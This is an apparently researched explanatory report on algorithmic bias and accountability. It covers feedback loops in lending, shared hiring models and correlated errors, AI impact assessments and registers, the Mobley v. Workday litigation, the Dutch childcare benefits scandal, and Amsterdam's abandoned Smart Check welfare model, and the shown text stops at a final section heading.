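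### Refused applicants who would have repaid

A patrol can add a crime to the records, but refusing a loan prevents the lender from recording a repayment. Ensign and colleagues note that hiring algorithms similarly get feedback only about people who are hired, and tools that predict re-offending get it only about released prisoners. Ruth's lender discovers its mistake if it approves someone who defaults, but never if it refuses someone who would have repaid.

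Suppose the postcode deduction led the lender to refuse 200 applicants, of whom 180 would have repaid. The lender has no repayment record for any of them, so a test on past borrowers cannot count those 180 mistakes. A new model built from the same records may repeat them.

The lender could find out by approving 40 of the 200 at random. If 36 of them (90%) repaid, and borrowers with similar incomes and credit histories in other districts repaid at about the same rate, the lender would have little reason to keep the deduction. It would lose money on the other four loans. An auditor could ask for such an experiment, but could not get the same evidence by examining the existing records more closely.

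### Five employers and one model

Suppose a well-qualified candidate applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects her with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject her is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 2 in every 1,000 such candidates. If all five use the same model and give it the same information, they all get the same answer, so the probability that all five reject her is 0.3, or 300 in every 1,000.

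In both cases, each employer wrongly rejects 30% of these candidates, so its own audit looks the same. Only someone who followed candidates from one employer to the next would notice the difference.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that this kind of convergence carries risks even when the shared algorithm is more accurate and nothing unexpected happens. Outcomes can also converge when the models are not identical. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that models trained on the same data reliably produced more uniform outcomes for individuals. For models built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks), the results were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it.

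*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often competing commercial products fail on the same cases. It compared three products for each of three tasks, using eleven datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the products had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472).

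Improving one product rarely helped the people whom every product failed. Amazon's tool for classifying text as positive or negative became more accurate on one dataset between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its errors on 78 texts that its two competitors also misclassified, but it began to misclassify 78 others that they also got wrong.

Toups and colleagues also compared two models that detect skin cancer. On images of the darkest skin tones, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On images of the lightest skin tones, they failed together slightly less often than independent errors would predict. Two dermatologists' errors coincided even more overall than the models' did, though the overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone. Using separate human decision-makers therefore does not guarantee that their mistakes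 will be independent.

Some cases are harder than others, which would make errors coincide even if the models had nothing in common. Toups and colleagues calculate that for this alone to explain their results, about a quarter of cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They conclude that difficulty is part of the explanation. They could not test the effect of shared components because the companies disclose so little.

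### Rejections across 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees.

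Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want auditors to test each position, and they note that the guidance on New York's hiring law does not address this.

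Of the people who applied for four positions, the models recommended 10% for none of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if those decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline and colleagues, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment were no more correlated across firms than they would be if each firm had decided independently. The contrast does not show that the shared vendor was responsible, because the experimenters had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a job, so some would get more rejections than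 others even if every employer used a different vendor. The vendor study also did not measure whether the games predict good work, so it cannot separate unsuitable candidates from those the models misjudged.

Applying more widely would have helped. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But under more realistic assumptions about where people apply, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. A recommendation only meant that a recruiter might look at the application.

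Employers that use language models could make similar mistakes even if they use different vendors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

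The researchers then had 20 language models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the models chose, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if 20 employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job. The models are older than those employers can use now, but the finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect newer models to disagree more.

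A high rate of exclusion does not necessarily mean that fewer people find work. If employers have 30 jobs to fill, they will hire about 30 people whichever models they use. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when every employer used the same model, because the successful ones could choose between several offers. In that market, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely in a market with random choices. A shared model could therefore help good candidates who have little time to apply. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also doubts that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and finds that concerns about people's control over their prospects count both for and against monoculture.

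These are good reasons not to treat every shared model as harmful. They are less reassuring for a suitable candidate whom the model misjudges, because the next employer that uses it will repeat the error. The vendor holds results from many employers, so it can look for such candidates, and a regulator could require it to. An individual employer can use a different kind of assessment, but it cannot tell from its own data whether its rejected candidates found work elsewhere.

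### Rules that burden one group more

A model with equal error rates can still do unequal harm because of how an organisation uses it. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 honest claimants in each of two groups, and its fraud model wrongly flags 5% of honest claims in both. The office checks group A's claims once a year. People in group B have irregular work, so they must renew their claims every three months, and the office checks each renewal. Group A gets 50 false flags a year and group B gets 200.

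A flag stops a person's payments permanently unless they appeal within two weeks. In group A, 80% of those flagged appeal in time, but only 40% in group B do, because the form is complicated and in only one language. Even if every appeal succeeds, 10 honest people in group A and 120 in group B lose their benefits.

An audit of the model would find a false alarm rate of 5% for each group. The office could prevent much of the harm without changing the model. Checking everyone once a year would reduce group B's losses from 120 to 30, and continuing to pay people until an official had investigated would prevent most of the remaining losses. The harm also depends on how severe the response is. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, small mistakes could lead to demands for full repayment.

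The hiring data include a real rule of this kind. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor result from someone who played while ill could count against them at several employers for most of a year. The rule affects people who apply for many jobs more than those who apply for one. Allowing an earlier second attempt would help them even if the models stayed the same. But Bommasani and colleagues did not measure this rule's effect separately, and there is less evidence about such rules than about biased targets or feedback loops.

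### Whether to repair the model or the system

Some critics conclude that the problem lies in the wider system rather than in the models being tested for fairness. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, warn that if ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information about a person, an algorithmic fix would "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". In policing, for example, they say a more accurate model would leave many of the ethical concerns unresolved. Ferrara's example is a route planner that optimises traffic across a city. It can take customers away from one neighbourhood's shops without making a wrong prediction about anyone.

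Another worry is that repairs make a bad system look respectable. Lum and Isaac point out that people could expect a police chief to justify sending patrols to a district, but software moves that responsibility to a black box that appears neutral and scientific.

The health-care study is the best evidence against the claim that repairing models is a distraction. Changing the model's target removed 84% of the measured bias. A sick patient who gets a nurse because of the new target benefits now, even if the wider inequality takes decades to remove. But the researchers found the fault only because they compared the scores with patients' actual health, which the model was not predicting. The repair also would not make it easier for Black patients to see a doctor.

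The critics are therefore right that auditors should look beyond the model, but a faulty model still needs fixing. Their case is strongest where the decision itself imposes a burden. Distributing extra nurses more fairly is clearly an improvement, but a city that distributes drug patrols more evenly may still be sending too many.

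## Who is made to answer for bias across a whole system?

If Ruth wins an appeal, her lender has to change one decision, and if an auditor finds a fault in the formula, the lender may have to change one model. Neither result helps applicants rejected by every employer that uses the same hiring tool, or families whose payments stop before an official has looked at their case. Governments have tried to address such problems by requiring organisations to assess a system's effects in advance, publishing lists of systems, and letting regulators stop a system. People can also sue as a group.

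### Impact assessments

Canada adopted one of the earliest duties of this kind in 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before using a system to make or support decisions about people, and to publish the results. The resulting score places the system in one of four levels. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also test for bias and give people a way to challenge decisions.

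A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its system's score. A system that scored 55% would then drop from the third level to the second, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The deduction rewards departments for adding safeguards, but they score their own systems.

Unlike most appeals, an assessment can come early enough to prevent harm. The directive does not bind companies or provincial governments, so it would not apply to a lender like Ruth's. In the published questionnaires, departments recorded what they expected their systems to do, which is weak evidence of what happened to people afterwards.

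Article 27 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by covering some private companies. It applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. (A formula as simple as Ruth's might not count as AI.) Before first using such a system, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, and how people will supervise it. It must also plan how to respond if the harm occurs, including how to handle complaints, and notify a regulator of the results of this assessment. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

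The requirement to describe how the system will be used could reveal faults outside the model. A benefits office that stops payments as soon as its model flags a claim would have to describe this practice and consider whom it could hurt. But Article 27 does not require an organisation to change or abandon a system if the assessment turns out badly. A regulator would have to read the assessment and use other powers to force a change.

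### Public registers

In November 2025 Canada also launched a public register of the AI systems its federal government uses, with about 400 entries. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that describes the register as offering visibility without contestability. A claimant can look up which systems a department uses, but she can't use the register to challenge what one of them did in her case.

Gaikwad and colleagues suggest four questions for any such measure: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the problem. A register may cover the first two and leave out the others. They found this pattern in North Carolina after interviewing nine members of the state's AI council and comparing 49 policy documents from 19 states. The state must keep track of its own AI systems, but its AI-specific protections for people who want to challenge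 a decision are only advisory. One document directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. An agency that fails to notify someone may therefore have to answer to its superiors, but not to that person.

A government can also remove rights like these while keeping the register. US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice, human review, appeals and a right to opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists and appeals but dropped the notice and opt-out. People can still appeal, but they may not know that AI was involved in the decision.

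Gaikwad and colleagues worry that registers could make the public trust a government's AI before anyone has a binding way to challenge it. They present this as a risk to test. Registers may also help journalists and lawyers work out what to ask about.

### Powers to stop a system

Unlike a register, data protection authorities can use the GDPR to ban an organisation from processing personal data, which in practice can shut down a system that relies on that data. The AI Act will let national authorities order companies to correct or withdraw high-risk systems.

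In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, in a settlement, from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The commission alleged that the chain's software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in stores in mostly Black or Asian areas. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The ban covered the whole practice, and no customer had to prove that the software had misidentified them. But Rite Aid had already stopped using the software in 2020.

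Even a regulator that acts in time may struggle to enforce its decision. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined 43 disputes about AI. Several European authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. Amazon continued a disputed practice while appealing against a fine.

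### *Mobley v. Workday*

American job applicants are trying to hold a software vendor responsible for bias across many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers that use its recruitment software. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at these companies and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

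Workday replied that employment discrimination law does not apply to it because it only supplies software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument. The law defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday's tools, including rejecting applicants. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but she allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling means that the law can apply to Workday if Mobley's allegations are true.

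In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim together. Workday had argued that employers use its recommendations differently and that applicants differ in their qualifications. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) accepts that these differences exist, but holds that the main question, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, is the same for everyone. The only immediate effect was that applicants would get notice of the case and could join it. After both sides had exchanged evidence, Workday could ask the judge to break up the group, which would leave each applicant to proceed alone.

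The group could be very large. Workday told the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" through its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the same 1.1 billion as applications processed. The figure is not a count of people rejected by AI under either description, because employers may have rejected many of the applications without using an AI feature.

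In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so this ruling could be vulnerable on appeal. In June she decided that California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also let plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software picks up signs of disability such as employment gaps, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

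### Workday's case against a group lawsuit

On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify class actions as well, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments:

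- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. Each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- There is no evidence that the features scored the great majority of the people who joined.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday had handed over does not include it.
- The applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

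The last argument gives a fair reason not to treat a rejection as proof of bias. According to the applicants' own filing, Workday's system handled about 356 million applications in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Most applications fail with or without AI. But the case is about whether older applicants as a group did worse where a feature was on, and this comparison can't show that.

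The missing data on age is a more serious problem for the applicants. Without it, they cannot easily check whether older people do worse, and the company can say that nobody has shown a disparity. (A graduation date on a CV might help them to estimate someone's age.)

Workday's argument that its customers configure the software may also weaken its case that it isn't their agent. Legally, Workday can be an employer's agent only if the employer has some control over it, and critics of the agency theory say that employers cannot control software whose rules they cannot see. Chang replies that employers keep enough control because they can switch features off, reconfigure them, override results or cancel the contract. Chang would not extend liability to a vendor that only stores applications without scoring them, which seems a sensible limit.

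Federal regulators are unlikely to take over the applicants' work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and in April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the agency theory still holds because it is based on the statute and the common law, not on the withdrawn guidance.

Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. Workday denies wrongdoing, and no court has found its software biased or ordered the company to change anything. If the group breaks up, thousands of people would each have to show what the software did to them, and few could afford to try.

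### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government had to answer for a system that harmed tens of thousands of families, but only after many years. Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their income and expected costs, and the tax office settles the correct amount later. In 2013, news that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits caused a political outcry, and the tax office came under pressure to find more fraud.

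From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The model had learned from past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a risk score, and officials examined the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International later reported that these officials were not told why a claim had scored highly, so they began each check suspicious of the claim but unable to test whether the score was justified.

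One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and unnecessary. Lawful residence mattered for the benefit, but the tax office could have checked that directly. It stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018. The tax office had also kept records of people's second nationalities for years after it should have deleted them, and had used nationality in investigations of organised fraud.

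People and rules determined what happened after a check. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they had not paid their full share, or could not document it, the office demanded the whole year's benefit back, even if the shortfall was a few hundred euros. Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an affordable repayment plan. Families lost homes and jobs because of debts they should never have had.

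Many families came to the office's attention through investigations of their childminding agencies, not through the model. A special team looked into agencies it suspected of fraud and could stop payments to all of an agency's clients at once. In 2014 it did this to hundreds of parents who used an agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that any of them had done anything wrong.

### Why the parents' appeals failed

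Many parents appealed, but they often could not find out what evidence was missing, and some waited years for a reply. Officials withheld relevant documents from courts and later gave parents files with many pages blacked out.

Better files would not have been enough, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law allowed nothing less than full repayment. A parent could therefore prove that she had paid almost everything and still lose. Each judgment made the next appeal harder, because lower courts followed it. The Council changed its interpretation only in October 2019, and its judges later acknowledged that they had kept to the strict one for too long.

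Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented parents from the Eindhoven agency, noticed that they had all received the same treatment. In 2017 the national ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families and called for compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax office, reached a similar conclusion in an internal memo that year. The office did not act on the report or the memo. The journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions, and from 2018 they gradually revealed how many families were involved.

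*Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, blamed ministers and officials, as well as parliament for passing the law and the courts for how they had applied it. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. It has since recognised more than 40,000, and many have waited years for a full settlement.

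The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for a secret blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters. These fines mostly moved public money from one part of the state to another, and they came more than three years after the tax office removed nationality from the model.

### What the model caused

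Pi and colleagues describe this as an algorithm with discriminatory logic built in. That is accurate but incomplete, because the model determined whom officials checked, while the repayment rule determined how much a mistake cost. An invented example shows these two effects separately.

Suppose the office checks 1,000 families, each receiving €10,000 in benefits. One in five families, Dutch and non-Dutch alike, cannot document €500 of their costs. Non-Dutch families make up 20% of claimants, but the model selects them for half of the checks.

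| | Non-Dutch families with a debt | Dutch families with a debt | Total repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased checks, full repayment | 100 | 100 | €2,000,000 |
| Random checks, full repayment | 40 | 160 | €2,000,000 |
| Biased checks, repayment of the €500 only | 100 | 100 | €100,000 |
| Random checks, repayment of the €500 only | 40 | 160 | €100,000 |

Repairing the model would move 60 ruinous debts from non-Dutch families to Dutch ones. Repairing the rule would cut every debt by 95%, but non-Dutch families would still face two and a half times their share of the checks. The office needed both repairs, because the first deals with discrimination and the second with most of the suffering.

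An explanation of the risk score would have helped with only one of these problems, because it could have shown parents and officials that nationality counted against an applicant. The model had nothing to do with parents losing €10,000 over €500, and anyone who read the demand for repayment could already see that this was unjust.

### Can individual complaints reveal a systemic fault?

In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that letting people contest government decisions can help uncover systemic errors. They want agencies to monitor how many challenges they receive and what these are about, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. They also say agencies should plan how to stop using a system if it proves impossible to challenge properly.

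In the Dutch case, thousands of parents protested and the system carried on, which suggests that this idea works only under certain conditions. First, someone has to see the complaints together. A parent with one letter might think she had made a mistake, whereas González Pérez had many clients with the same letter. The pattern then has to become public, which happened through the ombudsman's report but not through Palmen's memo. Finally, somebody must have a duty to act on it. Bovens is right that ombudsmen can be effective without the power to punish, but in this case the tax office could read the report and continue as before.

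Even if an agency pools its complaints, it hears only from people who are able to complain. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to 1,000 families in each of two groups, and does so wrongly for 100 families in group A and 300 in group B. Half of the wronged families in group A appeal, but only a tenth of those in group B. If all the appeals succeed, the office will count 50 mistakes in group A and 30 in group B, and may conclude that group A has the bigger problem. Checking a random 100 stopped payments from each group would find about 10 mistakes in group A and 30 in group B. An agency should therefore use complaints to learn what kinds of fault to look for, and a random sample to estimate how common they are.

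The other problem is that an appeal tests only whether a decision followed the existing rule. As long as Dutch judges thought the law required full repayment, the records treated a decision as correct when a parent lost her appeal against it. A low rate of successful appeals would have looked reassuring. The grounds of the failed appeals would have been more informative, since so many parents argued that the penalty was disproportionate.

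### How organisations respond to a challenge

Pi and colleagues identify six common ways organisations respond when people challenge them over AI. The organisations deny responsibility, deny or play down the harm, limit who can complain, defend the algorithm, withhold information, or make small concessions and delay larger ones. Several of these responses make it harder to learn from complaints.

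When Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people, nearly half of recipients lost a substantial share of their hours. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit and changes to the algorithm. Each exception helped one person but removed a complaint that might have helped the others. The state eventually abandoned the algorithm after lawsuits and a public outcry.

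Idaho refused to disclose its formula for disabled people's care budgets, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that, whatever the formula was, the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. The argument succeeded, and in 2017 the state became legally obliged to replace its system. It still had not finished by 2026, fourteen years into the dispute.

Other disputes ended quickly. In 2020 the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to set A-level grades. The prime minister called the results "robust", but within days of issuing the grades the government withdrew them and used teachers' assessments instead. Thousands of pupils had received their results on the same morning, everyone knew who was responsible, and a replacement was already available. Dutch parents got their letters at different times over many years, and the tax office could not reverse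 its decisions as easily once it had spent the money it recovered and told the courts that it was right.

Pi and colleagues chose varied cases that had attracted public attention, so their study cannot show how often each response occurs or how often challenges succeed. It probably omits disputes that an organisation settled fairly and quietly, as well as people who gave up. The study is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong after a complaint. They also found that a remedy for one person and a change to the system often happen at different times. Arkansas paid people back before it gave up its algorithm, while the chatbot company Character.AI restricted children's access before any of the families suing it had won.

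A rule could require an agency that loses an appeal on a ground that applies to other people, such as an improper input or a disproportionate penalty, to find everyone else in the same position and reopen their cases. After Ruth's successful challenge to the postcode deduction, her lender would then have to review every application it would have approved without the deduction. None of the rights to an explanation or a review described so far requires this.

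## What happened when Amsterdam built an explainable, bias-tested welfare model?

In 2019, as the childcare benefits scandal was coming to light, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. Officials wanted to avoid the tax office's mistakes. They chose a model that people could understand, tested it for bias, corrected the bias they found and asked welfare recipients for advice. They tried it on real applications before deciding whether to keep it. The project carried out most of the steps that lead from a commitment to fairness to a fairer system, and the city let outsiders check the results.

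The outsiders were journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. They tell the story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and explain their tests in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave them several versions of the model, but data protection law did not allow it to share applicants' records. Instead, the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the records and sent back only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the newsroom knows of. The journalists had to trust the city not to send false totals. They saw no sign that it did, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

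### What the model had to decide

Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. An investigation can delay money that people need, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first review. It gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

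The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

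The city used an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves people can read, so that staff could see which facts had raised a score. The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier applications for benefits. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could have been a proxy for ethnicity.

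Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud.

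### The advice the city received

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021 the city presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected that year of birth, then one of the inputs, was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

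The city removed age and some other inputs but continued with the project. The explanation had helped people object, because the council could pick out year of birth only after seeing which inputs the model used. But the council was only advisory, so the city could accept its comments on the inputs and ignore its conclusion.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city tested its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

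| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom the model flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch citizens by the measure in the second row and harsher on everyone else by the other three, so the city had to choose between them. It chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the second measured the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable people.

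The choice is reasonable, but wrongly flagging the same share of each group can leave individuals with unequal risks. The table implies that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. This difference would shrink in ordinary use, where most people in every group have nothing to investigate.

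By the city's measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. These disparities appeared even though the model's inputs excluded nationality and gender.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than others.

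### Reweighting the training data

The data scientists corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted when it learned. An invented example shows the idea. Suppose the records contain 500 people with a Western nationality, of whom 200 merited investigation, and 500 with a non-Western one, of whom 300 did. The weights below make the two groups look alike:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
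|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, did not | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, did not | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to treat an input as suspicious merely because it is common among non-Western applicants. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the data scientists need to know it to set the weights. American lenders that withhold data on race from their modellers could not make this correction.

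As the city wanted, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch citizens also disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that merited a closer look.

However, the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The groups also moved further apart in the share of flags that were wrong (the second row of the first table). Lighthouse Reports also found that the first model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that the correction widened this gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

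Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem. A model that treats migrants fairly on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every combination would be of limited help, because smaller groups have fewer cases, which makes it harder to tell bias from chance.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

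The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had wanted fewer investigations. The applications it flagged were about as likely to merit investigation as those caseworkers had picked. Bias also reappeared, but in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without.

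The city gives a more favourable account on its website openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This conflicts with the journalists' findings on effectiveness. If investigations rise from 100 to 130 and half still find nothing, the number that find nothing rises from 50 to 65. The journalists' account is more credible because they published their method and data, whereas the website gives only a summary.

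Neither account uses an ideal comparison. The Pulitzer Center version of the story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports explains that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' earlier performance, not with the old screening on the same applications.

### The decision to stop

De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to abandon the model because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In April 2024 the council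 agreed with the alderman. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

This can be seen as accountability working, because the city set conditions in advance, tested the model against them and stopped when it failed. The council was also a forum in Bovens's sense. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, because other parties would rightly have criticised him.

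This fairly describes how the project ended, but the earlier checks did much less. Deloitte and the city's privacy advisers had approved the model, and several impact assessments had not prevented the pilot. Council members first heard of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide. The public register was no better a safeguard. Before the pilot, the city wrote there that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry now marks the model as out of use, but it still contained both claims when the city last updated it in September 2025.

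The decision also left the old bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Chen is right that the city never tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. But in the pilot, the model did not prove fairer or more effective than the caseworkers, so this is a better argument for correcting their bias than for keeping Smart Check.

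### Why the correction failed

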